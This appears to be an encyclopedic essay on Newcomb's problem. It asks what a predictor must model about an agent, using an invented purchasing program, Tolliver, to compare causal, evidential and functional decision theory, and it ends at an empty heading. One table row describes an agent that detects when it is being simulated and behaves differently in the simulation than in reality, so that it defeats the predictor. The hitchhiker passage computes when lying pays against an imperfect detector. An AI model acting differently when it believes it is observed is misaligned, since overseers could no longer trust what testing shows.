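# Does predicting an agent require modelling how it decides? Newcomb's predictor and transparency between AI systems

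## Newcomb's problem and the ways to predict a choice

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. In the puzzle, someone or something, called the predictor, forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. Most of the writing since then is about what the agent should do. A separate question is what the predictor needs to know. It might do well enough by knowing how similar agents usually behave, or it might need a model of the agent's decision procedure, the process in a brain or a program that turns a situation into a choice. This question matters in practice wherever one AI system can inspect another's code or read its outputs.

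The set-up is as follows. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing, and has left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out the four outcomes:

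| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor predicted, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But if the predictor is usually right, most people who take one box leave with $1 million, and most who take both leave with $1,000.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

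Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose it is the same for both choices. An agent who one-boxes gets the million whenever the predictor is right, which is worth p × 1,000,000 on average. An agent who two-boxes gets a sure $1,000, plus the million whenever the predictor is wrong. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

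Collecting the terms in p gives 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when p exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the expected payoffs at 90% accuracy as $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

The threshold is this low only because the larger prize is a thousand times the smaller. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the general formula for the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. If the larger prize were only $10,000, the predictor would need to be right more than 55% of the time.

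Lewis's formula also covers a predictor that is better at spotting one sort of chooser than the other. The average of its accuracy on one-boxers and its accuracy on two-boxers has to pass the threshold, and this average can be very different from its overall success rate. Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the puzzle, that nearly everyone would surely take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast two-boxing every time and be about 90% accurate. It would be right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, so Lewis's average would be exactly 0.5 and one-boxing would gain nothing.

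Nozick doubted that the arithmetic determines what people would do. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, and he thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be correct. Neal suspects that Nozick was wrong and that many people would still take only one box at 60% accuracy.

### What three decision theories advise

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box, so the probability q that the agent gives to the box being full stays fixed whichever act it considers. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes for every value of q, however good the predictor is. The standard objection is that one-boxers end up richer, and causal decision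 theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of them also grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, but still consider one-boxing itself a mistake.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) says the agent should think about what its decisions "reveal" instead of what they cause. One-boxing is excellent news about the opaque box, so EDT recommends it whenever p exceeds 0.5005. But p has to be the agent's own probability given everything else it knows. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If the contestant knows that such students nearly all take both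 boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

Functional decision theory (FDT) holds that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modelled. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and the predictor's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. If the model is accurate, a procedure that outputs "one box" also does so in the model, and the box is full, so FDT advises one-boxing. FDT and EDT disagree about an imagined case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Standard EDT advises against smoking because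 smoking would be evidence of cancer, while FDT advises smoking because a lesion contains no model of anyone's choice. The method of prediction therefore matters to FDT's advice, and philosophers dispute whether a predictor that relies only on something like nationality gives an agent any reason to one-box.

Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 show 39.0% of respondents accepting or leaning towards two boxes, 31.2% towards one, and 30.8% giving some other answer. Those shares come from 1,071 philosophers; another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. A breakdown of the same survey, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, shows much stronger support for two boxes among decision theorists, with 73% for two and 21% for one, though the sample included only 48 of these specialists.

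Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, argue that the two camps are solving different problems because they write down the joint probability of forecast and choice differently. One-boxers take the predictor's accuracy as given, so the probability of each forecast depends on the choice, while two-boxers treat forecast and choice as independent. These assumptions contradict each other, and on their view specifying which one is meant resolves the puzzle. Neal objects that assuming independence ignores the one point everybody agrees on, that the predictor has some skill. CDT requires only that the choice doesn't cause the forecast, so the two can still be correlated. The objection seems right, but it doesn't explain where the correlation comes from, which depends on how the predictor works.

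### Five ways to forecast one agent

Tolliver is an invented agent, a program that buys supplies for a shipping firm and negotiates with sellers in written English. A predictor has to fill the two boxes before Tolliver is offered them. The predictor can use five kinds of information, each involving more of a model of Tolliver than the one before.

The predictor can start with group-based prediction, which forecasts an agent's choice from how similar agents usually behave, without modelling how this agent decides. It might know only that Tolliver comes from a vendor whose programs mostly one-box. Neal argues that this method would work on people today, since almost every habit differs somewhat between groups. In Neal's example, 80% of a population belongs to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that always predicts the majority choice of each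 person's group will be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers, both far above the accuracy EDT needs to recommend one-boxing.

A predictor with access to Tolliver's logs can use the program's past behaviour instead. If Tolliver has passed up small sure gains for larger likely ones in earlier deals, it may do so again. Neal recounts an experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992) that gives a rough idea of how well such a record predicts a choice. They told 40 people that a program had analysed their answers to earlier questions and predicted their choice. No such program existed, and 65% of the participants one-boxed. Afterwards the experimenters found a simple rule that, applied to the earlier answers, would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They picked the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate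 for others.

Tolliver's statements and writings are a richer source, because they can cover situations Tolliver has never met. It may have told a seller that it always leaves the thousand, or drafted a memo on why one-boxing pays. These give the predictor something like Tolliver's reasons, but it still has to assume that Tolliver's words match what it will do.

Simulation doesn't need that assumption. The predictor copies Tolliver, gives the copy the same two boxes and watches what it chooses. Lewis called simulation the potentially predictive process "par excellence", and he accepted many kinds of replica, including an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer and beads on an abacus. Even a poor replica can predict better than chance. For a deterministic program with known inputs, an exact copy gives the right answer every time. If Tolliver draws random numbers, the copy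 has to draw the same ones.

Simulating a human being is science fiction, but Neal argues that only a simulation could make a predictor nearly perfect, because people have ample time to think again after the boxes are full. If the predictor uses such a simulation, and a good enough simulation of a person's thoughts is itself conscious, then someone facing the boxes cannot tell whether they are the original or the copy. The copy's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even CDT recommends one-boxing in this case.

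Finally, the predictor can read the source code of Tolliver's decision procedure and prove that it outputs "one box" whenever the inputs describe a Newcomb problem. A simulation gives one answer for one set of inputs, while a proof covers every input that meets its conditions. The proof holds only for the code the predictor read, so the predictor also has to know that this code will run.

### Average accuracy and accuracy under deviation

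A predictor's average accuracy is the share of its forecasts that are correct, over the agents and choices that actually occur. Its accuracy under deviation is how often it would still be correct if an agent departed from its own usual pattern or that of its group. Suppose that Tolliver one-boxes on 98 occasions out of 100 and that a predictor forecasts one-boxing every time. Its average accuracy is 98%, but its accuracy under deviation is zero, because it is wrong both times Tolliver two-boxes. A predictor that runs an exact copy of Tolliver would have an average accuracy of 100%, which is only slightly higher. The two predictors' forecasts differ only when Tolliver two-boxes, and a short record may not include any such occasions.

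Scoring the predictor separately on one-boxers and two-boxers does not remove the difficulty. In Neal's two-group example, the predictor can be right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger one. But the forecast for a member of the smaller group does not depend on what that member chooses. People who do not know which group they are in can treat their own choice as a clue to their group, and so to the forecast, but those who know both their group and the predictor's rule learn nothing more about the forecast from their choice.

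This is also why an unusual agent has grounds to discount a predictor's impressive record. In Neal's variation on the graduate student's story, she used to be a military intelligence officer and does not know how her fellow students choose. The oracle could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still have no skill in predicting former intelligence officers. As the record improves, it gets harder to believe that one is such an exception, and few people could believe it at 99.99%.

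Leslie (1991) imagines a more telling kind of record, in which he has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could, and the predictor has been right every time. Such a chooser has no usual pattern for the predictor to use, so the successes are evidence that the predictor stays accurate even when a choice departs from what past behaviour would suggest. FDT's case for one-boxing needs this kind of accuracy because it depends on the assumption that if the agent's procedure had given the other answer, the predictor's model would have given it too.

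### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem of prediction

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Lewis showed that it contains Newcomb's problem. In his version, two separated players can each take $1,000 (defect) or decline it (cooperate), and each receives $1 million if and only if the other declines.

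| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You $1,000,000; other $1,000,000 | You $0; other $1,001,000 |
| You defect | You $1,001,000; other $0 | You $1,000; other $1,000 |

In Lewis's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, your payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice replacing the prediction. Lewis treats the other player as a replica of you, probably a poor one, whose decision is some evidence of yours. As in Newcomb's problem, under EDT you should cooperate if you think the two of you will choose alike even slightly more often than chance. Under CDT you should defect even against a perfect psychological twin, and Lewis agreed that you should. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that two such twins who follow CDT get $1,000 each, while two who follow FDT cooperate and get $1 million each.

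In that version the players are merely alike, and neither can inspect the other or make its choice depend on the other's. Suppose instead that Tolliver is playing against another program, that each can inspect the other before acting, and that the other program cooperates only if it forecasts that Tolliver will. The other program is now a predictor in the full sense, and Tolliver gets the million if the program can reliably forecast that Tolliver will cooperate. If Tolliver follows the same rule, each program's choice depends on its forecast of the other. Simulation then never ends, because a faithful copy of Tolliver has to run a copy of its opponent, which has to run a copy of Tolliver, and so on. Programs that read each other's code can sometimes avoid this loop by proving things about the code instead of running it.

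## Arguments about whether the method of prediction matters

The most demanding way to predict a program's choice is to prove it from the code. Philosophers have argued more about predictors that know hardly anything about the agent and still predict well. Under FDT, an agent should one-box because it and the predictor's model of it run the same procedure. MacAskill (2019) objected in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most predictors would have no such model.

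The predictor might know that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or it might know how the agent has acted before. Or it might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle to leave the box behind. None of these predictors runs or represents the agent's algorithm, and each only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. FDT disregards mere statistical correlations, so it would presumably take both boxes in these cases. MacAskill concludes that FDT two-boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. He argues that it therefore loses much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

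### A predictor that knows only nationality

Suppose that 100 Scots and 100 English people face the boxes, and that 90 of the Scots take one box while 90 of the English take both. The predictor asks only for nationality. It fills the opaque box for every Scot and leaves it empty for every English person, so its predictions are 90% accurate.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Scots (box full) | 90 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
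| English (box empty) | 10 people, $0 each | 90 people, $1,000 each |

The one-boxers average $900,000 and the two-boxers $101,000, the same figures as for any other predictor that is right about 90% of each group. Yet within each nation, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers are richer on average only because most of them are Scots. A Scot who normally takes one box but this time takes both still finds the opaque box full. If all 90 one-boxing Scots switched, each would gain $1,000, and the predictor's accuracy would fall from 90% to 45%.

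EDT recommends one-boxing to someone who doesn't know where they come from, because the probability that the box is full is 0.9 if they take one box and 0.1 if they take both. For someone who knows the predictor's rule and their own nationality, the probability doesn't depend on their choice. It is 1 for a Scot and 0 for an English person, so EDT, like FDT, recommends taking both boxes, as it does in the graduate student story. Several replies posted beneath MacAskill's critique defend two-boxing in these cases, and one adds that it would be worrying if FDT did anything else. MacAskill's objection then applies only to agents who don't know which cue the predictor uses or whether they have it.

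FDT may well tell these agents to one-box too. Let d be the agent's probability that the forecast follows its procedure, so that the box is full if the procedure outputs "one box" and empty otherwise. With probability 1 − d the forecast rests on something the procedure cannot alter, and then the box is full with some probability q either way. The two options are worth

one-boxing: d × 1,000,000 + (1 − d) × q × 1,000,000

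two-boxing: (1 − d) × q × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

The terms in q cancel, and one-boxing has the higher expected value when d exceeds 0.001. An agent that knows the predictor relies on nationality sets d at zero and takes both boxes. An agent that knows only the predictor's record would have to be more than 99.9% sure that some crude cue explains that record before two-boxing became the better choice under FDT. MacAskill may be right that crude methods far outnumber simulations, but few agents who don't know how the predictor works could be that sure.

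### What makes a forecast depend on the choice

FDT's defenders accept the verdict about nationality. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that a blue-eyed follower of FDT knows the predictor looks only at eye colour. This agent takes both boxes because the prediction doesn't depend on its decision procedure.

The same paper reaches the opposite verdict about another predictor with no model of the agent. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for them tomorrow. He has already decided, based on a prediction, whether to wait in Damascus or Aleppo, and the traveller will die if they are in the city he chose. Death might have simulated the traveller, but he might instead have an appointment book that lists where everyone will be, in which case he would know nothing about how the traveller decides. Levinstein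 and Soares argue that if the book is reliable, its entry still depends on the traveller's decision procedure, because the book lists Damascus as a result of the procedure outputting "stay".

The book is accurate under deviation, unlike eye colour. If the agent's decision procedure had given the other answer, the book's entry would have been different, but the agent's eyes would still have been blue. Reliability doesn't separate the two cases, since eye colour is a 99% reliable guide to what blue-eyed people do. MacAskill contrasts running the agent's algorithm with mere correlation, and a predictor like the book fits neither description. But such a book is hard to imagine outside a story. Some process had to write the entries before the traveller chose, and unless it could see the future, it would have needed something like a model of the traveller to get them right.

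Yudkowsky and Soares also define dependence broadly. In a passage quoted in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, they require an FDT agent to imagine that its decision function behaved differently and that every predictor of that function had forecast accordingly. This is a problem because logic fixes a deterministic function's output for a given input, so supposing a different output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. When MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which that sum fails, he finds either a mathematics so different that there are no atoms or electrons, or a contradiction from which every statement follows. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar point about proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false assumption. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and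 would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of how similar two procedures must be for their outputs to vary together. They reply that it is clear what depends on what in the cases they discuss, which is true, but largely because the dependence is stipulated. A commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that CDT also takes the causal structure of a problem as given and doesn't explain how an agent learns it. CDT still has an advantage, because people have established ways of testing causal claims, while FDT's defenders have to show that a comparable test exists for dependence on a procedure.

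### Where the advice changes

MacAskill also objects to how FDT treats the cases between the crude and the sophisticated ones. Suppose a brain lesion makes people likely to one-box and, by a separate physical route, causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. Nobody is predicting anything, so FDT treats the link as a correlation and two-boxes. If somebody instead looks for the lesion and puts the money in by hand wherever they find it, that person is a predictor, so followers of FDT will presumably want to one-box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that sending the same influence through a person should matter so much. He then imagines a series of cases in which the mechanism gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, so that at some point a tiny physical change has to flip FDT's advice.

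A person who predicts by looking for the lesion is doing what the eye-colour predictor does, and an FDT agent two-boxes against both. The agent's decision procedure has no effect on the lesion, so it makes no difference whether the lesion determines the money directly or through a person's prediction.

MacAskill's gradual series is harder to answer. Other replies to him point out that any theory that picks the best option will switch abruptly somewhere. A traveller choosing between two hotels will switch when one becomes a penny more expensive than the other, which is harmless because the two are equally good value at the switching point. The comparison helps FDT only if dependence comes in degrees. If d rises smoothly along the series, the advice flips at d = 0.001, where one-boxing and two-boxing are worth the same. If a process either runs the agent's algorithm or doesn't, MacAskill's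 complaint stands, because a single tiny step takes one-boxing from losing $1,000 to gaining $999,000 relative to two-boxing.

A pragmatic version of FDT, proposed in 2026, keeps the abrupt changes in FDT's advice and aims to specify where they occur. An agent following it starts with CDT's recommendation as the default. It then looks for other processes whose output matches its own decision, applying the tests people ordinarily use to judge whether two programs compute the same function. For each candidate, it works out what it would gain if its choice settled both outputs, and weights that gain by the probability that the match is real. It departs from the default only if the weighted result is better. The advice for four predictors is as follows.

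| How the predictor works | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the agent's nationality | Two-box | No decision alters the agent's nationality |
| Trusts a shrewd person's gut feeling | Usually two-box | The forecast follows the decision only loosely |
| Runs a faithful simulation | One-box | The simulation and the agent choose alike |
| Runs a simulation, but the agent can tell when it is inside one | One-box if simulated, two-box if real | The simulation gets the box filled and the real agent takes everything |

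The last agent collects $1,001,000, and the predictor is wrong about it every time. Copying the agent's code exactly does not help the predictor, because the copy and the original receive different inputs and the agent responds to the difference.

The verdict on the shrewd human is doubtful. With the standard prizes, one-boxing pays if the predictor is more than 0.1 percentage points more likely to fill the box for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer. A perceptive judge of character could surely manage that. Two-boxing would be right only if the larger prize were much smaller, or if the agent could pass for a one-boxer and then take both boxes.

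### Whether two processes run the same procedure

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning in that country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If the sign marks a positive number there, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and that the algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody interprets its outputs. If he is right, a predictor that simulates the agent runs the agent's algorithm under one interpretation but not under another, and whether FDT recommends taking one box or two depends on the interpretation.

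FDT does not need a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. Call the two calculators' functions f and g. For every sum x, g(x) = −f(x), so anyone who knows one calculator's display can work out the other's. Mathematicians call functions isomorphic when they match after relabelling. One reply to MacAskill applies this to the boxes, arguing that if the simulation outputs "une boîte" where the agent says "one box", the agent can still compare what happens when both give the one-box answer with what happens when both give the two-box answer. The predictor's rule for filling the box determines which labels correspond.

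This reply brings back a problem that MacAskill foresaw. On most accounts of computation, there are many ways to map a process's physical states onto computational ones, so each process runs many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. An FDT agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined making a different choice, though the economy is plainly irrelevant to the boxes. The pragmatic version of FDT avoids this by counting only matches that the agent can find, check and use, and nobody has proposed a usable match between a brain and an economy. Someone could construct a mapping after the fact to fit any record, but would have no reason to expect it to fit the next case.

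The check is easy to describe for programs. Suppose that Tolliver, the purchasing program, always one-boxes. A tester makes 100 copies, rewrites a random 50 of them to two-box, and lets the predictor examine all 100 before it fills any boxes. A predictor that goes by Tolliver's vendor makes the same forecast for every copy and gets 50 right. A predictor that runs the code gets all 100 right. The tester only has to check whether the contents of the boxes follow the change in the code, not decide which algorithm anything is "really" running. The score on the rewritten copies directly measures accuracy under deviation. Nobody can rewrite a person like this, so the question is much harder to settle for human choosers.

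### Whether an accurate predictor must contain a copy of the chooser

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a good enough predictor must run a simulation of the chooser so detailed that it amounts to a copy. Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He imagines a chooser who stands in front of the boxes, thinks about a hated counsellor at summer camp, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, a predictor has to know about the camp, the counsellor and the candy bars. Since a chooser could base the decision on any memory, Aaronson argues that whoever can reliably predict the choice can predict everything else about the person. As in Neal's version of the argument, the chooser may then be the simulated copy,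 and so should take one box.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid this. Suppose the chooser takes one box with probability p, and the predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with the same probability. Aaronson shows that the chooser's expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is largest when the chooser always takes one box (p = 1).

Readers objected that the predictor has to forecast only one decision, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the chooser could bring any other part of the brain into the decision at will. Another reader doubted this, because people have limited computing power and can't base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. The strongest objection was that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor would only have to check whether the chooser knew and accepted it.

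The nationality predictor doesn't model the chooser at all and is right 90% of the time, so Aaronson's claim can't be about accuracy in general. It applies to a predictor that stays right whatever the chooser decides to base the choice on. How much of the chooser such a predictor has to model depends on how much of the chooser's mind affects the choice. Defenders of FDT describe a predictor called Omicron, who cannot predict what a person will draw on a whiteboard but can predict whether that person will one-box. Omicron ignores the person's memories and moods and considers only the decision procedure, which in a follower of FDT may be little more than a comparison of two payoffs. If 99 choosers in 100 decide this way and the other one decides by counting letters, Omicron predicts the 99 correctly and has an even chance of being right about the last, which gives an average accuracy of 99.5%.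 She would also have a better than one-in-three chance of predicting 200 such choosers without a mistake. So even the record of Aaronson's predictor, which has played hundreds of times and never been wrong, need not mean that it holds a copy of anyone.

The two arguments for one-boxing therefore apply to different predictors. Aaronson's works only if the chooser might be the simulation. Omicron models only the payoff comparison, so a chooser who is also thinking about something else, such as summer camp, can be sure of not being Omicron's model. FDT's argument requires only that the model include the chooser's decision procedure, so it applies to Omicron as well.

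### Two-boxing whatever the method

Schwarz defends two-boxing whatever the kind of predictor, on CDT's usual ground that the agent's actions don't affect what is in the opaque box. He argues that if the box is empty, then in ordinary English an agent who took only that box would get nothing. He allows that with a very reliable predictor the sentence can also be read another way, so that the agent would have found a million because the predictor would have foreseen the choice. He thinks the ordinary reading is still available in that case, and is much more natural than the other when the predictor is less reliable.

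Schwarz also questions the claim that followers of FDT end up richer. Among agents who face the same boxes with the same contents, those who follow CDT do better. Followers of FDT come out ahead only if the comparison includes the fuller boxes they tend to face. Even then, the result depends on the environment, since someone might reward followers of CDT and punish followers of FDT.

However, how well the like-for-like comparison works depends on the method of prediction. With the nationality predictor, 10 Scots in 100 take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. With a perfect simulator, nobody who takes both boxes finds the million, so nobody collects the extra $1,000 on top of it. Causal decision theorists can answer that an option may be the best one even if nobody who is offered it ever takes it. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises in the similar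 case of a person deciding whether to pay a blackmailer.

He also objects to how FDT treats shared procedures. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would much rather exist. So FDT recommends having children, while CDT recommends against it. The case involves no predictor. If sharing a procedure is enough for dependence, an FDT agent must consider everyone who has ever used that procedure on the same problem, including people whose choices are long past.

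MacAskill makes a similar point with a predictor that does simulate the agent. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the predictor put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has left a note saying that she predicted "right" and that the bomb is there. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because if the agent's decision procedure had output "left", the simulation would have done so too and there would be no bomb. The agent therefore burns to death to save $100, which MacAskill thinks violates the basic constraint that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the better one.

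Defenders of FDT reply that the story covers only the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor fails. An agent whose procedure outputs "left" saves $100 in all the others, which is a good bargain unless it values its life at more than 10^26 dollars. That is true for an agent that has not yet looked in the boxes, but MacAskill's agent has looked, and knows that if it goes left the prediction was wrong. The predictor's accuracy, however she achieved it, gives that agent a reason to go left only if it should still weigh possibilities it can see are not actual. Parfit's hitchhiker, who must decide whether to pay for a rescue that has already happened, raises the same question.

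### CDT agents and predictors of themselves

If the method of prediction never matters to a CDT agent, someone with an accurate enough method can exploit the agent. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

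The buyer can be predicted to choose at most one box, so at least one of the two contains $3. Whatever the buyer believes about the forecast, their probabilities that each box holds money must add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or more. A CDT agent expects that box to be worth at least $1.50 and buys it for $1. But the seller foresees the purchase 75% of the time, so the box the buyer takes holds $3 only 25% of the time. On average, it is worth 75 cents and the buyer loses 25 cents.

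Levinstein and Soares discuss a case of Ahmed's with the same structure. Death can predict perfectly whether the traveller will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and fleeing is now free. For $1 the traveller can buy a truly random coin to make the choice, and Death cannot predict how it will land. The traveller is certain to die without the coin but has an even chance of survival with it, which is worth $499 after the price of the coin if the traveller values life at $1,000. A traveller who follows CDT holds Death's location fixed while comparing the options, so at least one of staying and fleeing always appears to be worth $500 or more, and the traveller does not buy the coin.

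Some causal decision theorists, such as James Joyce, hold that agents should treat their own leanings as evidence about the forecast and keep deliberating until their beliefs settle. This doesn't help in either case. The traveller concludes that Death is equally likely to be in either city, so staying and fleeing are still worth $500 each. The buyer's two probabilities still add up to at least 1. Defenders of CDT also can't easily reply, as with Newcomb's problem, that the set-up rewards irrationality, because the buyer can walk away and lose nothing. Levinstein and Soares leave open that some other version of CDT might buy the coin.

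Oesterheld and Conitzer's second scenario suggests that a CDT agent can believe in a reliable predictor of itself but can't use that belief when choosing a box. Critics of CDT sometimes draw the broader conclusion that the agent cannot hold the belief at all. In the scenario, the seller offers the day before the sale to cancel it for 20 cents. The CDT buyer expects to buy a box the next day and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays, and loses 20 cents for certain when it could have refused both offers. To expect the 25-cent loss, it has to believe that the seller can predict it.

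The seller's profit also depends on how she predicts. Suppose she bases her predictions on nationality and expects every Scot to choose the left-hand box, so she puts $3 in the right-hand one. A Scot who knows this buys the right-hand box and makes $2. The seller can count on making money only if her buyers don't know what her prediction is based on, or if her prediction would have been different had they chosen differently.

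## Arguments about pretence and changes of mind

Most agents that have to predict one another can't inspect each other's brains or source code. They rely on words, faces and manner, and their predictions can be wrong in two ways. An agent may feign a disposition it lacks, or it may have the disposition when it is observed but lose it before it acts. A more accurate reading of the agent's present state exposes pretence, but it can't detect a change of mind that hasn't happened yet.

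### The hitchhiker who cannot lie

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver is a stranger, and Parfit promises a large reward for a lift home, which he can pay only after they arrive. He is "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would only make him worse off, so he would not pay, and he knows this. He is also transparent, because a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. The driver sees that the promise is false and leaves him in the desert for the night.

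Parfit's stranded driver would have done better if he had been disposed to keep promises even when doing so would be worse for him. Deciding to pay would get him home, but Parfit argues that he can't decide to do what he knows he will not do.

The hitchhiker benefits from being trustworthy here only because he can't lie successfully. Suppose instead that he has some chance of doing so, that the lift is worth $500 to him and that the reward is $100. If the driver believes honest promises with probability a and false ones with probability b, an honest hitchhiker gets a × $400 on average and a liar gets b × $500. The honest hitchhiker does better only when a is more than 1.25 times b, so the liar always does better if the driver believes both equally often. If the driver believes 90% of honest promises, for example, honesty is better only if the driver believes fewer than 72% of false ones.

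The driver has no model of how the hitchhiker decides. The hitchhiker forecasts his own choice, and his face reveals the forecast. If he had been disposed to pay, he would not have blushed, so the blush is accurate under deviation. But it is only as accurate as his knowledge of himself, because someone who wrongly believes that he will pay makes the promise without blushing.

Under both CDT and EDT, the hitchhiker should keep the money once he is home, because paying can't cause a lift he has already had and gives him no new evidence about it. Under FDT, he should pay if the driver's reading of him depended on his decision procedure.

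### The toxin and the scanner

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, rules out pretence. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner, which you are sure is reliable, checks whether you have the intention. If you do, the money reaches your account by ten in the morning, and you are free to change your mind and not drink.

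A million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking the toxin can't affect that. If you see this in advance, you expect not to drink, and so you don't intend to. You also can't plan to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, because if you plan to drop it, you don't really have it. The contract forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or signing away your fortune if you fail to drink. Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, so people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like.

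On this view, anyone who wins the money and then doesn't drink must have failed to foresee the change of mind. You might sincerely intend at midnight to drink, wake up a millionaire, and only then notice that you have no reason to drink. The scanner made no mistake, because you did have the intention at midnight. Kavka's story even allows for a record in which past winners drank less often than past losers.

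Suppose that 100 people take up the offer, that 40 of them intend to drink at midnight, and that only 10 of those 40 do. The scanner identifies all 100 intentions correctly. As a forecast of who will drink, its verdict is correct for 70 of the 100 people, but for only 10 of the 40 it rewarded. A better scanner would not improve this forecast, because those 40 formed the intention to get the million, and that motive is gone once the scanner's verdict has secured the money.

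Wapner (2024) replaces the scanner with a fallible lie detector and puts the accuracy of current methods at 70% to 80%, both for accepting true statements and for catching lies. At 80% accuracy, a liar who claims to intend to drink collects $200,000 on average, and a sincere person collects $800,000. A perfect detector would cut the liar's average to zero and raise the sincere person's to $1 million, even if the sincere person then changed their mind.

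To predict whether you will drink the toxin tomorrow, when the money is already in your account, the billionaire would need either a record of how you have treated such plans before or a model of how you reconsider them. If he paid based on that prediction instead of what you intend at midnight, the offer would become a version of Newcomb's problem in which you see the million before you choose.

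### Gauthier's condition for constraint to pay

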